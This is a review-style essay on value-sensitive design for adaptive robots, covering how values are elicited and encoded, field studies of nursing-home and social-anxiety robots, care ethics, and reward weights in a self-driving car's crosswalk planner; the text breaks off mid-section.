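# Value-sensitive design for adaptive robots: eliciting values, encoding them in behaviour and learning from the people affected

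## What value-sensitive design is, and what changes when the robot adapts

Value-sensitive design is a method for building technology around the values of the people it affects, including people who never chose to use it. Batya Friedman, Peter Kahn and colleagues at the University of Washington began developing it in the 1990s, at first for technologies such as web browsers and office displays. Researchers have since applied it to drones, care robots, chatbots and self-driving cars. In this literature, a value is something people consider important in life, such as privacy, dignity or safety.

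An adaptive robot changes its behaviour after deployment, in response to data from its surroundings or its users. A vacuum cleaner that learns which rooms get dirty is a simple example. Designers who want the robot to serve people's values have to find out what those values are (elicitation) and turn them into something that steers behaviour, such as a rule, a limit or a number in a formula (encoding). They then have to keep the behaviour acceptable while the robot continues to learn. Community norms, the shared expectations in a particular group or place about how to behave, complicate this because they differ from one household to the next and change over time. Designers usually hope that people's own reactions will keep the robot's behaviour acceptable. Whether they do, and how anyone could tell, is much less settled than the rest of the method.

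### Three kinds of investigation

Value-sensitive design starts from the premise that no technology is neutral. *Addressing Value Tensions in the Design of Technologies to Support Older Persons* explains that any design choice promotes some values and demotes others, whether or not the designer has thought about it. For example, the maker of the humanoid robot Pepper chose round edges for safety, a limited set of components to keep the price down, and large manga-like eyes for a pleasant look. Schmiedel, Zhong and Eyssel (2023), in *Towards a Wave Approach for Value Sensitive Design in Social Robotics*, treat these choices as physical expressions of the manufacturer's values, and add that it is unclear how far those values match what Pepper's various users care about.

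To make such choices explicit, designers carry out three kinds of investigation. In a conceptual investigation, they work out whom the technology affects and which values are at stake. In an empirical investigation, they question or observe those people through interviews, surveys, workshops and field trials. In a technical investigation, they examine which values an existing design supports or hinders, or build something that supports the values they have identified.

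Direct stakeholders are people who use or operate a system, and indirect stakeholders are people it affects although they don't use it. Together they are the affected people. If three people share a flat with a robot vacuum, the flatmates who schedule and empty it are direct stakeholders. Guests are indirect stakeholders, as is the neighbour downstairs who hears it through the ceiling. A flatmate who hates the vacuum and never uses it is an awkward case, because the definition makes them an indirect stakeholder in their own home.

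To decide which of these people's values to consider, designers can start from a list that Friedman and Kahn drew up, which later grew to thirteen entries. It includes privacy, autonomy, informed consent and freedom from bias, as well as values an engineer might not think of, such as courtesy and calmness. Critics of the list would rather let values emerge from the people concerned. Umbrello and van de Poel (2021), in *Mapping value sensitive design onto AI for social good principles*, see weaknesses in both approaches. A list can miss values peculiar to a situation, but people asked without prompting may not mention something that matters to them, and the designers may not have invited the right people. For the vacuum, the list would prompt someone to think of calmness, but it probably wouldn't prompt them to consider whether the vacuum frightens the cat.

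The investigations have no fixed order. According to the Public Sphere Project's *Value Sensitive Design*, a project can begin from a value, a technology or a context of use. One pass is also not enough. *Designing for Human Rights in AI* (2020) explains that a prototype often reveals a conflict that nobody noticed on paper, which sends the designers back to the conceptual work. For example, flatmates who approved of a camera in an interview may feel otherwise once they see themselves in the app's cleaning log.

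Conflicts of this kind are called value tensions, because serving one value, or one person's values, means compromising another. Designers can handle them with "value dams and flows", a technique that Miller, Friedman and colleagues used in 2007 on a company's groupware. The designers first discard any option to which even a small share of stakeholders strongly object (the dams). From what remains, they favour the options that a good share find appealing (the flows). Suppose the vacuum's designers consult the three flatmates and nine regular guests about three versions of the vacuum, with a camera that uploads footage, a camera that processes everything on board, and no camera at all. Two guests strongly object to uploading, so the designers discard that version, even if the flatmates would enjoy watching the cat from work. Nine of the twelve people like the on-board camera because it helps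 the vacuum steer around socks and cables, and four like the version without a camera, so the designers choose the on-board camera. The procedure gives a minority something close to a veto, but only if the designers consult them. The designers must also decide what share of stakeholders has to object before they discard an option.

### From privacy to a camera requirement

Agreeing that privacy matters does not tell an engineer what to build. The value hierarchy, which the Delft philosopher Ibo van de Poel set out in 2013, fills the gap with a chain of reasons running from a value, through a norm, down to a design requirement that someone can test. For the vacuum it might run like this:

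- Value: privacy.
- Norm: do not film guests.
- Requirement: no image showing a person stays in the vacuum's memory for longer than one second, and none leaves the device.

A tester can check the requirement in an afternoon by walking twenty people past the vacuum and then searching its memory and network traffic for pictures of them. The requirement is broader than the norm because it protects flatmates as well as guests. A vacuum that deleted only pictures of guests would have to recognise faces to tell who was a guest, so it would do little for privacy.

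Designers can read down the chain to see how each level serves the one above, or up to see why each level is there. An engineer who finds the one-second limit annoying can then see what would be lost by dropping it. But the same value can lead to different chains. Another designer could take privacy to mean that guests should know when the camera is on, and choose a bright red light instead of a deletion rule. Bozdag and van de Poel, who applied the approach to news recommenders in 2013, conceded that usually "more than one translation is possible". The hierarchy does provide a written record of the choice, which other people can dispute.

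Umbrello and van de Poel add a distinction that becomes important once a machine starts optimising. Values the design should promote become criteria to satisfy as far as possible, while values it should respect become boundary conditions that any acceptable design has to meet. Clean floors are a value to promote. If privacy is a boundary condition, the robot may not keep a photograph even if doing so would help it clean better.

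Critics have also long complained that none of this shows the values people report to be worth serving. The flatmates might all agree, for example, that filming the cleaner is fine. Noëmi Manders-Huits argued in 2011 that designers using the method risk inferring what they ought to do from what people do value, and others have objected that it lacks an ethical theory to settle which values take priority. Some researchers supply one, as in the care-centred version of the method for healthcare robots. Friedman and her co-author David Hendry chose not to tie the method to one theory, because moral theory is full of disagreement anyway. Umbrello and van de Poel take a middle course, in which designers consult stakeholders but uphold values such as human autonomy and the prevention of harm whatever the consultation finds. This seems safer for a robot that learns from its users, since it can learn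 bad norms as easily as good ones.

### How many projects get as far as a machine

In theory, the method moves from philosophical analysis to technical design and back, but few published studies have followed it in full. Winkler and Spiekermann (2018), in *Twenty years of value sensitive design*, reviewed the literature from 1996 to 2016 and found 219 papers they could read. Of these, 106 applied none of the investigations and 63 only analysed values as concepts. Just 17, about 8%, developed a technology using all three investigations.

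Even those 17 left large gaps. Three described a specific or reproducible way of identifying stakeholders. Seven acknowledged that values might conflict, but the only structured method they offered for dealing with this was dams and flows. In 11 of the projects, the researchers looked through existing technology for features that would serve a value, such as encryption for security, and relied mostly on their own background knowledge. Only four reported going back from one investigation to another.

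Gerdes and Frandsen reviewed almost three decades of the method in 2023. Their main worry was that researchers frequently neglect technical investigations. In *Toward a Clearer Process for Value Sensitive Artificial Intelligence*, Cociancig and Heuer (2026) examined 37 studies that applied the method to AI systems, including robots and drones. Thirty-four studies included a conceptual investigation and 21 included all three kinds, so Cociancig and Heuer could not confirm this neglect in AI work.

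The improvement is probably smaller than it looks. Before counting, Cociancig and Heuer excluded 155 publications that applied no investigation, whereas Winkler and Spiekermann's 219 include such papers. They also counted technical investigations that didn't produce a working machine. In most cases, researchers had translated values into design requirements, often with little explanation of how.

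Both reviews found little iteration, and the newer one found less, with only one of 37 studies reporting that it repeated any phase of the design. Some teams collected users' reactions to a prototype but left the redesign for future work. The true number may well be higher, because reviewers can only count what papers report. Still, so few studies report acting on feedback that this literature offers little guidance for designing robots that are supposed to act on it every day.

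### Why learning strains the method

If a team never revisits the design of a kettle, its faults stay the same. Umbrello and van de Poel argue that with machine learning, faults may not stay fixed. They imagine a tax office that trains a neural network to select tax returns for extra scrutiny. Freedom from bias is an obvious value here, and the traditional method handles the first steps well. The designers bar the network from using ethnicity as an input, then notice that postal codes can stand in for ethnicity and bar those too.

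Building values into a system that learns isn't enough to ensure that it will respect them. The training examples may be skewed, or a network trained on civil servants' decisions may pick up their prejudices. Even if the designers deal with both problems, the network's decisions can still amount to a biased rule that nobody wrote and no single input contains. Umbrello and van de Poel call this kind of bias emergent, because it is an unforeseen result of the learning, and opaque, because a person inspecting the network may not be able to see it. In this way, a system that goes on learning can "disembody" the values its designers built in.

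The same thing could happen to the vacuum even if it still meets its camera requirement. Suppose it learns when each room is empty from the dirt it collects and how often people switch it off. After a few months, its schedule amounts to a record of who sleeps at home and who has had company. It has never stored a picture of a guest, so it would still pass the camera test, but much of the privacy the test was meant to protect is gone. Learning can also add a benefit that nobody specified. If the flatmates keep stopping the vacuum during phone calls, it may learn to avoid occupied rooms, making the flat calmer than the vacuum's designers planned.

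Umbrello and van de Poel think the problem can be overcome. The tax office could train its network to score well on both fairness and fraud detection. Their larger proposal is to extend value-sensitive design over the whole life of the system. Designers still analyse the context, identify values, formulate requirements and build prototypes, but they continue prototyping once the system is in use. They monitor it, and when it fails to respect a value or affects a new one, they redesign it and repeat the process. They should also state requirements that a test could show to be unmet, and run those tests in stages, starting in the laboratory and then moving outside it.

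Umbrello and van de Poel apply the proposal to Corona Datenspende, an app that a German public health institute used to collect data from people's smartwatches during the COVID-19 pandemic. Using the app was voluntary, but employers or transport companies might have started to require it, and people who wanted to keep their freedom of movement might then have switched off their phones. Pseudonyms and local data storage don't prevent such effects, because the effects arise from what people do with the app. Umbrello and van de Poel therefore recommend trials of increasing size, much as with new drugs.

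The argument is sensible, but they applied their procedure to the app only on paper and after the fact. They also say little about what exactly to monitor, how often, or who decides that a value has failed.

### When the people change

In the tax office and in the flat, the machine changed while people's values stayed the same, but values also change. Van de Poel (2018), in *Design for value change*, observed that writers on value-sensitive design had paid little attention to how values may change while people adopt and use a technology. TU Delft's *How to incorporate changing values in new technology?* gives an example from social media, where, after fake news and political polarisation spread, truth and harm prevention emerged as new values in decisions about which messages to allow.

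Change can enter the value hierarchy at any level, and it helps to know which. When a flatmate starts working from home, "don't vacuum at noon" may become a new norm, while the value behind it, calmness, stays the same. If a flatmate has a baby, quiet may then matter more than clean floors. And if guests who didn't mind cameras begin to object after a scandal in the news, a requirement that once satisfied everyone no longer does, even though the vacuum hasn't changed.

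Van de Poel proposes a taxonomy of value change and technical features for coping with it. His keywords are adaptability, flexibility and robustness. In the flat, a robust vacuum would stay acceptable through most value changes without being altered, perhaps because it has no camera. A flexible one would let the flatmates use it differently, with a shutter over the lens or a quiet mode, while an adaptable one could itself change.

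A learning robot is attractive because it can follow people's norms as they shift, without waiting for the next version. But the same learning can also make it lose a value that nobody wanted changed. One of the proposals Cociancig and Heuer collected is that AI systems should be able to adapt to stakeholders' feedback. They also report a gap in research on how stakeholders' values change after deployment.

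### Three speeds of feedback

In a feedback loop, people's reactions change the robot's behaviour, which then prompts new reactions. Some of these loops run much faster than others.

Anyone in the room can correct the vacuum in seconds, even if they have never heard of the app. A guest pushes it away with a foot, or a flatmate says "stop", and it turns round. But the effect may not last past the evening.

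Learning across encounters takes days or months, as the vacuum collects many such incidents and alters its routes and hours. It now has to interpret these incidents, which are poor evidence of what people want. A flatmate may switch the vacuum off because it is too loud, the time is bad, a guest looks uncomfortable, or the flatmate has just tripped over it. The vacuum will learn something from each of these, quite possibly the wrong thing. It also learns from a narrower range of people, because the flatmates generate data every day and a guest perhaps twice a year.

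Redesign by the makers takes months or years, but it can fix problems that the other two usually can't. Schmiedel and colleagues distinguish three repairs, depending on what an evaluation with stakeholders finds. If the designers built in the wrong values, they have to return to the stakeholders and analyse their values again. This would apply to the vacuum if no one in the flat ever cared much about the camera but everybody hated the noise. If the designers chose the right values but derived the wrong requirements, they revise the requirements. For example, guests might still feel watched even though the images are deleted on time, in which case the red light was perhaps the better idea. If the values and requirements were both right, the designers fix the engineering, such as a bug that keeps images for an hour. Schmiedel and colleagues describe their scheme as still rather theoretical,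 but it is a useful check on what a learning robot can be expected to do for itself. Learning mostly adjusts behaviour within requirements that somebody else wrote, so a vacuum that learns only from its off switch can't find out that it should have had a light.

### What would show that the loop works

Showing that feedback keeps a robot aligned with community norms is harder than showing that the robot responds to feedback. It requires measuring the norms repeatedly, independently of the signal the robot learns from, and comparing the robot with one that does not adapt.

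The need for repetition follows from value change. A survey in the month of purchase shows that the vacuum suited the flat that month.

The measure of how well the robot behaves should be independent of the signal it learns from, because learning is bound to improve that signal. Suppose a vacuum learns to avoid whatever makes people press "thumbs down" in the app, and a year later complaints have dropped by half. The vacuum may be behaving better, but the flatmates may also have given up pressing the button, or the vacuum may have learned to run when nobody is home to press it, which still disturbs the neighbour downstairs. Complaints would fall in all three cases. A better measure would not use the app. Every few months, researchers would ask a new sample of affected people, including guests and neighbours, which of a set of described actions they find acceptable. They would then check the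 vacuum's logs and measure the mismatch between robot and norms as the share of its actions that these people find unacceptable.

A comparison robot is necessary because people get used to a robot even if it doesn't learn. Suppose flats are chosen by lot to get either a vacuum that learns or one that looks the same but has its learning switched off. Over a year, the mismatch falls from 20% of actions to 8% in the flats with learning vacuums, and from 20% to 12% in the others. Of the 12-point fall in the first group, 8 points would have happened anyway, as people grew more tolerant or moved their furniture, and the other 4 are due to the learning.

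Even then, a robot might close the gap by getting people used to its own habits. Friedman and Hendry's theory gives a reason to expect some of this. The book review *Value sensitive design* describes their "interactional stance" as the view that people design tools and the tools in turn shape human life. Researchers could check for this by asking people in both groups of flats to judge the same set of actions. If those who live with learning vacuums have come to accept things that the others still reject, part of the 4 points comes from a change in the people, and somebody has to decide whether that change is welcome.

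A trial like this costs money, and a manufacturer has little reason to sell a vacuum designed not to learn. A cheaper version would switch the learning on at different dates in different homes, so that each home serves as a comparison until its own start date. Winkler and Spiekermann were already asking in 2018 for best practices whose long-term effects had been evaluated.

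## Asking people what they value: robots for nursing homes

At a nursing home in Switzerland, caregivers and therapists walk with residents who need support on the way to therapy. In *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?*, Zhong and Schmiedel (2025) asked people there what they would expect of a robot that took over the job. They included people who would never operate the robot as well as those who would, and reported where the groups disagreed.

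The robot receives the assignment, finds the resident, reminds them of the appointment, guides them to the therapy room, keeps in contact with them on the way (mainly by talking) and hands them over to the therapist. Five residents, eight caregivers and five therapists took part as direct stakeholders, and three relatives and two bystanders as indirect stakeholders.

Each interview lasted 30 to 45 minutes. The interviewer went through the six tasks, asking open questions about what mattered to the participant in the way each task was currently done and if a robot were involved. The interviewer then showed the participant fourteen cards, each naming and defining a value, such as calmness, courtesy or privacy. For each task, the participant picked the three most important cards and explained the choice. Asking open questions before showing the list is a sensible way to address the weaknesses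 that Umbrello and van de Poel saw in relying on either alone. The study also included two 90-minute focus groups. In one, three residents watched a real robot act out parts of the job. A caregiver accompanied them, which may have made them less frank about the staff.

Zhong and Schmiedel then sorted the transcripts into 315 short codes, merged these into 104, and assigned values to them. A second team member assigned values independently, and the team discussed any differences. The final list had 22 values, made up of the fourteen from the cards and eight additions, such as individuality, collaboration, efficiency and humour, the last of which came from a bystander.

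The ranking of the 22 values comes from counting mentions, since nobody ranked them directly. Competence came first, followed by individuality, trust and safety, with autonomy well down the list. Zhong and Schmiedel suggest that this is because autonomy comes up mostly when a resident refuses therapy, while safety matters throughout the trip. Yet when a resident refuses therapy, every group put the resident's autonomy first. The count therefore mostly reflects how many of the six tasks a value is relevant to. It also gives more weight to the views of staff, who made up 13 of the 23 participants. An engineer who used these counts as weights in a formula would give autonomy little influence in the one situation where every group wanted it to be decisive.

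### Where residents, staff and relatives disagreed

Everyone accepted that a resident may refuse therapy, but the staff, relatives and bystanders wanted the robot to try some persuasion first. One relative said it "should motivate but not decide". The residents did not ask for persuasion. Therapists also wanted a message whenever somebody refused, so that a person could step in.

Zhong and Schmiedel recommend the value hierarchy for turning such findings into requirements, but leave that for later. Here the value would be autonomy and the norm would be "encourage, but do not decide". A possible requirement is that the robot drops the subject after a second refusal. The number is debatable, since one therapist said that staff always try at least twice, while a resident might think once was enough.

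A limit like this becomes more important if the robot learns. Caregivers and therapists know from experience what kind of encouragement works on each resident, and they would like the robot to adapt in the same way, based on the resident's reactions. But a robot that learned only from attendance would also learn which residents give in when asked repeatedly. The same therapist doubted that a robot could tell whether a resident was still deciding or had already decided.

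The walk back caused a sharper disagreement. Some residents wanted to return to their rooms alone. One was reluctant to tell a robot where to go, and another did not want to burden it. A caregiver replied that some residents cannot judge the danger, and that staff may then be unable to find them. Zhong and Schmiedel propose that the robot negotiate, accept the resident's decision and then notify the staff, who can intervene. This is a reasonable compromise, but the researchers devised it instead of having residents and caregivers work it out together. A resident who is then met by a nurse may feel that the robot's agreement meant little. *Nursing Staff's Perspectives of Care Robots for Assisted Living Facilities*, a systematic review, reports that nursing staff elsewhere also have mixed opinions about who should control a care robot, for much the same reasons.

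The relatives influenced the design most on the subject of small talk. Everyone wanted pleasant, personal conversation on the way to therapy, and residents seemed willing to let the robot know about their hobbies and former jobs. But all three relatives disliked the idea of giving it information about the family. This affected them directly, because a robot could repeat family matters in a corridor to people they had never met. One relative and one bystander suggested that the robot start without a file on the resident and learn only what the resident chooses to tell it. Zhong and Schmiedel largely adopt this suggestion. Their robot would talk about current events, take up personal topics only if the resident raised them, and avoid sensitive ones. In the language of dams and flows, the relatives' objections were enough to dam an option that other people found attractive.

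Confidentiality is harder to arrange because caregivers and therapists hoped the robot would carry reports about residents' condition from one to the other, while one resident, pointing to the card for trust, was convinced that anything told to the robot would stay confidential. The proposed solution is for the robot to ask residents' permission before reporting that they are unwell.

People also picked the same card for different reasons. To residents, respect meant accepting their decisions, whereas two relatives thought a respectful robot should show some polite authority, or residents would not follow it. One resident was content for the robot to knock, come in and explain itself, but another wanted it to wait for permission. People's explanations are therefore more useful to a designer than their choice of cards. Some were specific enough to test straight away. For example, residents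 wanted a robot overtaking them in the corridor to pass on their left, adjust its speed and give a signal.

The study included only five residents, all from one home, so its findings don't establish what nursing-home residents in general want. Zhong and Schmiedel warn that priorities may differ elsewhere and change over time, and call for studies that follow people for longer.

### From a sticky note to a value

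Much depends on how a researcher decides which value a remark expresses. *Value Elicitation for a Socially Assistive Robot Addressing Social Anxiety* (Poprcova, Lefter and colleagues, 2025) describes this step in enough detail for readers to follow it. Social anxiety is an intense discomfort in social situations, with a strong fear of being judged. The robot would let people rehearse such situations in private.

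Eight academic researchers, most of whom develop or study technology for mental healthcare, attended a workshop of about 70 minutes. They read a story about Tim, a PhD student who practises job interviews and conference questions with a robot. In two groups of four, they wrote risks, benefits and design ideas on sticky notes. Each person had four marks to place on the notes they found most important or inspiring. Each group then discussed the scores and presented its favourites. Afterwards the first author coded the notes and grouped the codes into themes, and the team discussed them until everyone agreed.

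Take one note from the second group, "Less able to act naturally in social settings", which somebody had put under risks:

1. The group's marks placed it among the notes of high importance.
2. In the coding, it joined worries about addiction, shame and a lack of self-reflection in a theme of behavioural, psychological and emotional values.
3. The researchers turned the worry into something positive that a robot should protect, and named it "behavioural adaptation".

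The name "behavioural adaptation" is debatable, because it could also describe what the participant feared, which was that people would adapt their behaviour to the robot. "Authenticity" or "spontaneity" seems closer to the note. A different note, about whether robot feedback was "even good", became two values, meaningful feedback and acceptance.

The story may also have suggested some of the answers, so it is hard to know how much of what the participants said was their own. The story ends with Tim worrying that people will notice how rehearsed he has become, which is close to the note about acting naturally. It also describes a robot that adjusts its responses to Tim's anxiety. A participant then proposed an "interactive/adaptive exposure programme", from which the researchers derived adaptivity, one of their main values.

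Poprcova and colleagues did not recruit people with social anxiety as users, but they say that doing so is the next step. The Swiss study is stronger here because residents spoke for themselves and a second person checked the coding. But its researchers also named some of the values themselves. When participants linked talk about a resident's life to the card for curiosity, the researchers added "individuality", which became the second most frequent value. Showing participants the finished list would be an easy check in both studies. Designers can also ask people to choose between concrete examples and infer a rule from their choices, which depends less on how researchers name the values.

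### The objection that people may want the wrong things

Even if the researchers name people's values correctly, Manders-Huits's objection still applies. What people value does not settle what designers ought to do. A resident may want no reminders, a daughter may want hourly reports on her father, and a manager may want fewer staff. All three may be sincere, and interviews cannot determine which wishes deserve to shape the robot. People also get used to poor treatment, so a resident whom busy staff have hurried for years may not think to ask for patience.

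The philosopher Aimee van Wynsberghe accepts the objection and answers it by adding an ethical theory. Van Wynsberghe (2016), in *Service robots, care ethics, and design*, explains that her care-centred version of the method draws its values from care ethics. This tradition starts from people's relationships, roles and responsibilities, where other theories start from consequences or duties. She follows Joan Tronto, who divided care into four stages and attached a value to each:

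- Someone notices that another person has a need (attentiveness).
- Someone takes on the task of meeting it (responsibility).
- Someone does the physical work, and does it well (competence).
- The person who received the care shows whether it met the need (responsiveness).

Van Wynsberghe usually calls the last value reciprocity, to stress that the person receiving care has an active part in it.

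The theory gives designers a reason to refuse some of what people ask for, because care responds to needs, and a need is something a person cannot survive or be well without. In her example, water is a need and beer is only a want. Needs also differ from person to person and can change within the hour, so care ethics also gives designers a reason to keep asking.

This answers only part of the objection. Van Wynsberghe leaves open what people need to be well, so the theory can't be used to decide whether walking back alone is a need. If it is, avoiding a broken hip is surely another. She describes care ethics as a starting point, after which designers still have to weigh consequences and duties. She also allows that someone could base the method on a different theory, and two teams with different theories might reach different verdicts about the same robot.

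Her version also has a narrower scope, applying only where a robot joins a practice that responds to a need and the one in need takes part intentionally. A milking robot qualifies because the cow walks up to it to be milked. A tomato-picking robot does not qualify, nor does a robot vacuum, because a floor cannot take part intentionally. Van Wynsberghe accepts that infants and people in a coma cannot take part in this sense, although they deserve care. The same seems true of some residents with very advanced dementia, so the method may not cover everyone in the nursing homes where designers would want to use it.

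### Six steps and three ways of lifting a patient

The care-centred version compares a practice before and after a robot enters it. Van Wynsberghe's example, from the slides of a talk called *Understanding the complexity of care in context*, is lifting a patient in a nursing home. It fits her six steps as follows:

1. Describe the practice without the robot, as it really happens. A caregiver uses a remote control to operate a mechanical lift, which raises the patient from the bed and lowers them into a chair.
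2. Analyse how the four care values appear in that practice. The patient hangs quite high while the caregiver watches the remote control, so the two have no physical contact and little chance of eye contact.
3. Describe the robot. Van Wynsberghe considers two. RI-MAN, from the Riken institute in Japan, lifts the patient by itself. HAL, made by the company Cyberdyne, is a powered frame that the caregiver wears and that takes some of the weight.
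4. Analyse the practice again with each robot in it.
5. Compare the results, including any effects on people's roles and relationships.
6. Recommend a design, a redesign, a way of introducing the robot, or a policy.

The comparison in step 5 looks like this, with each cell naming who or what supplies the value:

| Care value | Mechanical lift | RI-MAN | HAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attentiveness | Caregiver, perhaps distracted by the remote control | Robot | Caregiver and patient |
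| Responsibility | Caregiver and lift | Robot | Caregiver and robot |
| Competence | Lift, but without social skill | Robot | Caregiver and robot |
| Responsiveness | Caregiver, who judges whether the lift is complete | Robot | Caregiver and patient |

Van Wynsberghe recommends HAL for nursing homes and hospitals. Patients lifted by RI-MAN would learn to trust the robot, and she asks whether they would still trust the caregiver later on. Patients who don't trust their caregiver may not be honest about their symptoms or take their medication. She suggests RI-MAN for private homes.

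Interviews about lifting could easily miss this, because few people asked about a hoist would bring up medication. Describing current practice honestly also keeps the comparison fair, since the robots should be compared with a remote-controlled lift, which already does rather badly on attentiveness, and not with an ideal nurse. For the therapy escort, the same steps would draw attention to what a caregiver does on the walk besides finding the way, such as offering an arm or noticing a new limp.

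Researchers disagree about whether a robot could itself be attentive. Van Wynsberghe thought in 2016 that a sufficiently intelligent robot might one day recognise changing needs and become a partner in care. *Care ethics and the transformation of care* (2026) rejects this for present social robots. They detect cues and produce responses, but attentiveness in Tronto's sense includes understanding that another person's need makes a moral claim on you. The robot seal Paro, for example, gives the same comfort regardless of who is holding it or why they are upset. The disagreement matters less when a robot mainly has to detect quickly that a resident is about to fall than when it has to decide whether a resident is refusing therapy out of tiredness or despair.

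The lifting verdict is also one analyst's judgement, and the example includes no interviews with patients or measurements of their trust. *From care practices to speculative vignettes*, a 2024 care-home study, reports that no empirical study known to its authors had yet followed the care-centred method. In *From Moral Will to Moral Skill*, Landuyt (2026) works on making the steps usable for engineers.

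### What people do not think to mention

Elicitation also assumes that people can see how a robot might go against their values. Abbo and Belpaeme of Ghent University tested this in *Users' Perspectives on Value Awareness in Social Robots* (2023), using focus groups with 17 volunteers from northern Italy, aged 15 to 29. After hearing what a "value-aware" home robot might be, the participants designed one on paper, looked for problems with it, and wrote a short review as though they owned it.

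Twelve of the 17 reviews were positive, and eight described coming home to find the housework or dinner done. In one of the less positive reviews, the owner found the robot asleep in the bed. The most common worry was that the robot would hurt someone, often in ways familiar from science fiction, followed by the worry that it would send private data elsewhere. Abbo and Belpaeme conclude that people are largely unaware that a robot's behaviour might not match their values, and so are not concerned about it. They think researchers should be the ones to identify the moral problems.

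That conclusion seems too strong. The groups were small and young, so we may learn little from them about people in their eighties. More importantly, the participants did much better once the facilitator asked them to criticise their designs. Many groups changed their minds, and one redesigned its perfectly discreet robot to make bystanders aware of its presence. Participants wanted the robot to know what it may repeat to others and how to break bad news. Some, like the Swiss residents, thought it should knock before entering a room. One participant imagined a robot given conflicting orders to clear the table and to leave it alone. The robot would ask why, learn that somebody wanted another glass of water, and then decide whom to obey.

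A more modest reading is that people seldom raise the mismatch themselves but can produce useful norms when given a concrete situation. This would favour interviews that go through a robot's tasks one at a time, though researchers would still have to choose the situations well.

### Values that come up only after the robot arrives

Asking stakeholders about their values before they interact with a robot will not reveal every ethical concern. Abbo, Belpaeme and Spitale (2025), in *Concerns and Values in Human-Robot Interactions*, argue that some concerns, such as dependence on a robot, emerge from the interaction itself and change over time.

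To map such concerns, they reviewed 43 papers on social robots in healthcare, education and private homes, and discussed the results with six experts in ethics and philosophy of technology. The final list has eight values (agency, connectedness, privacy, autonomy, equity, dignity, virtue and welfare) divided into 26 topics. Each topic is either an opportunity or a concern, and some form pairs. Under agency, for example, a robot can make someone more independent of other people, but it can also make them dependent on the robot. Under connectedness, a robot can provide company, but it can also replace human company. Abbo and colleagues built the list into a web tool, the HRI (human-robot interaction) Value Compass, in which designers describe their robot's setting and then answer questions about the topics. Twenty researchers tried it in a pilot study.

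Several of these concerns could apply to the therapy escort. After a year of following the robot, a resident who used to know the way to the therapy room might no longer be able to find it alone. Relatives might visit less because the robot keeps the resident company, a possibility the experts raised about companion robots in general.

The argument is plausible, but the evidence is indirect. Abbo and colleagues worked from published papers and from experts' discussion of fictional scenarios that the team had drafted with ChatGPT. They did not follow people living with robots, so the Compass records what researchers worry about, not how often it happens. The researchers and the experts were also mostly Western. A designer can use the Compass as a reminder to look for dependence, but somebody has to go back to the home to find out whether residents are becoming dependent.

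This effort is of little use if it does not reach the people who build the robot. In *A robot with human values*, Giesbers, Rijswijk and colleagues (2025) applied value-sensitive design to a robotic system for the agri-food sector and looked at what the method added. It broadened the technical researchers' view of non-technical requirements, but it remained unclear how to deal with conflicting values and when in the project to use the method. Giesbers and colleagues also found that the method did not account for how values depend on time and context, and that putting values into practice was a further constraint.

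The Swiss study has similar gaps. Its researchers proposed their own resolutions to the conflicts, interviewed people during a single period, and left turning values into features for later. The last constraint that Giesbers and colleagues report is that the method loses its effect when another company supplies the technology, and better interviews would not remove it. A nursing home that buys a finished robot has no way to make it overtake on the left, even after asking every resident how it should behave in the corridor.

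## Writing values into a reward function: a car approaching a crosswalk

In 2018 Sarah Thornton, a doctoral student at Stanford University, her supervisor Chris Gerdes and their colleagues designed a speed controller for a self-driving car that approaches a crosswalk while a large parked vehicle blocks its view. *Value Sensitive Design for Autonomous Vehicle Motion Planning* (Thornton, Lewis and colleagues, 2018) describes how they applied a modified form of value-sensitive design, starting from the values of safety, legality and mobility. It is an early case of the method being implemented in working code, which drove a real car.

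On most stretches of road a driver can serve all three values at once, but here they conflict. Somebody may be crossing behind the parked vehicle, and the law requires the car to yield to them. Crawling or stopping is safest, but it delays the passengers and the drivers behind. Steering round the parked vehicle may mean crossing the centre line. As *How Driverless Cars Think*, in Issues in Science and Technology, points out, a developer can make a car that always drives as safely as possible or always follows the law, but not one that always does both, and the technology doesn't determine which should take priority.

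Debate about the ethics of self-driving cars has focused on the trolley problem, in which a car must choose whom to hit. Roff (2018) argued in *The folly of trolleys* that design choices hidden in the mathematics matter far more morally. Her argument begins with the kind of model Thornton used.

### Planning around someone who may not be there

The model is a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard way of planning when the planner can't see everything that matters. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present situation and the action taken, so the planner can ignore how the situation arose. Thornton (2018), in *Autonomous Vehicle Speed Control for Safe Navigation of Occluded Pedestrian Crosswalk*, describes an early simulation based on a road on the Stanford campus. Her model has five parts:

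- The state is the true situation, made up of the car's speed, its position on a 60-metre path, and whether a pedestrian is crossing.
- The actions are eleven settings from 0% to 100% of the desired speed. A separate program does the steering.
- The observations are what the sensors deliver, namely whether a detector has picked out a pedestrian and how much of the road ahead is out of sight.
- The belief is a list of probabilities, one for each possible state. It starts out even, and the program revises it after every observation.
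- The reward is a number attached to what the car does in a given state. The program looks for the actions with the highest expected total.

In Thornton's reward function, the car earns 100 points for reaching the end of the path. It loses 50 for failing to yield to a pedestrian in the crosswalk, and 5 for driving faster than 6 metres per second (about 22 km/h) when it can't detect a pedestrian. Everything else scores zero.

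The first number stands for mobility, and the second has to cover both legality and most of safety, because the list has no separate term for hitting someone. Thornton describes the speeding penalty as orders of magnitude smaller than the penalty for a collision, but 5 is only one order of magnitude smaller than 50.

To revise the belief, the program multiplies the probability it had predicted for each state by how likely the latest observation would be in that state, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Suppose a poor detector reports a pedestrian on 50% of its looks at an empty crosswalk and on 65% of its looks at an occupied one. If the belief that someone is crossing starts at 50%, one look without a detection lowers it to 41%, and it takes seven in a row to bring it below 10%.

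How low the belief has to be before the car drives on depends on the rewards. A simplified example, with one decision and an invented price for delay, shows how:

1. Let p be the believed chance that a pedestrian is in the crosswalk. Rolling on costs 50 if someone is there and nothing otherwise, so its expected cost is 50p.
2. Stopping costs a delay of 5, whether or not anyone is there.
3. The car stops when 50p is greater than 5, which means when p exceeds 0.10.
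4. If the designers double the penalty to 100, the car stops when p exceeds 0.05.

With the poor detector, the car would now need nine looks without a detection instead of seven. Halving the weight on delay would have had the same effect as doubling the penalty, since only the ratio between them matters. A designer who decides what a passenger's time is worth therefore also decides how much risk a pedestrian should bear. The passenger is a direct stakeholder and the pedestrian an indirect one, so the designer has resolved a value tension by choosing a number, perhaps without noticing.

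### The near miss and the car that got stuck

Thornton compared the planner with two other controllers. An "oracle" was given the pedestrian's exact position, as if the pedestrian were wearing a GPS unit. A simple baseline had no model of pedestrians and drove more slowly when more of the road was hidden from view.

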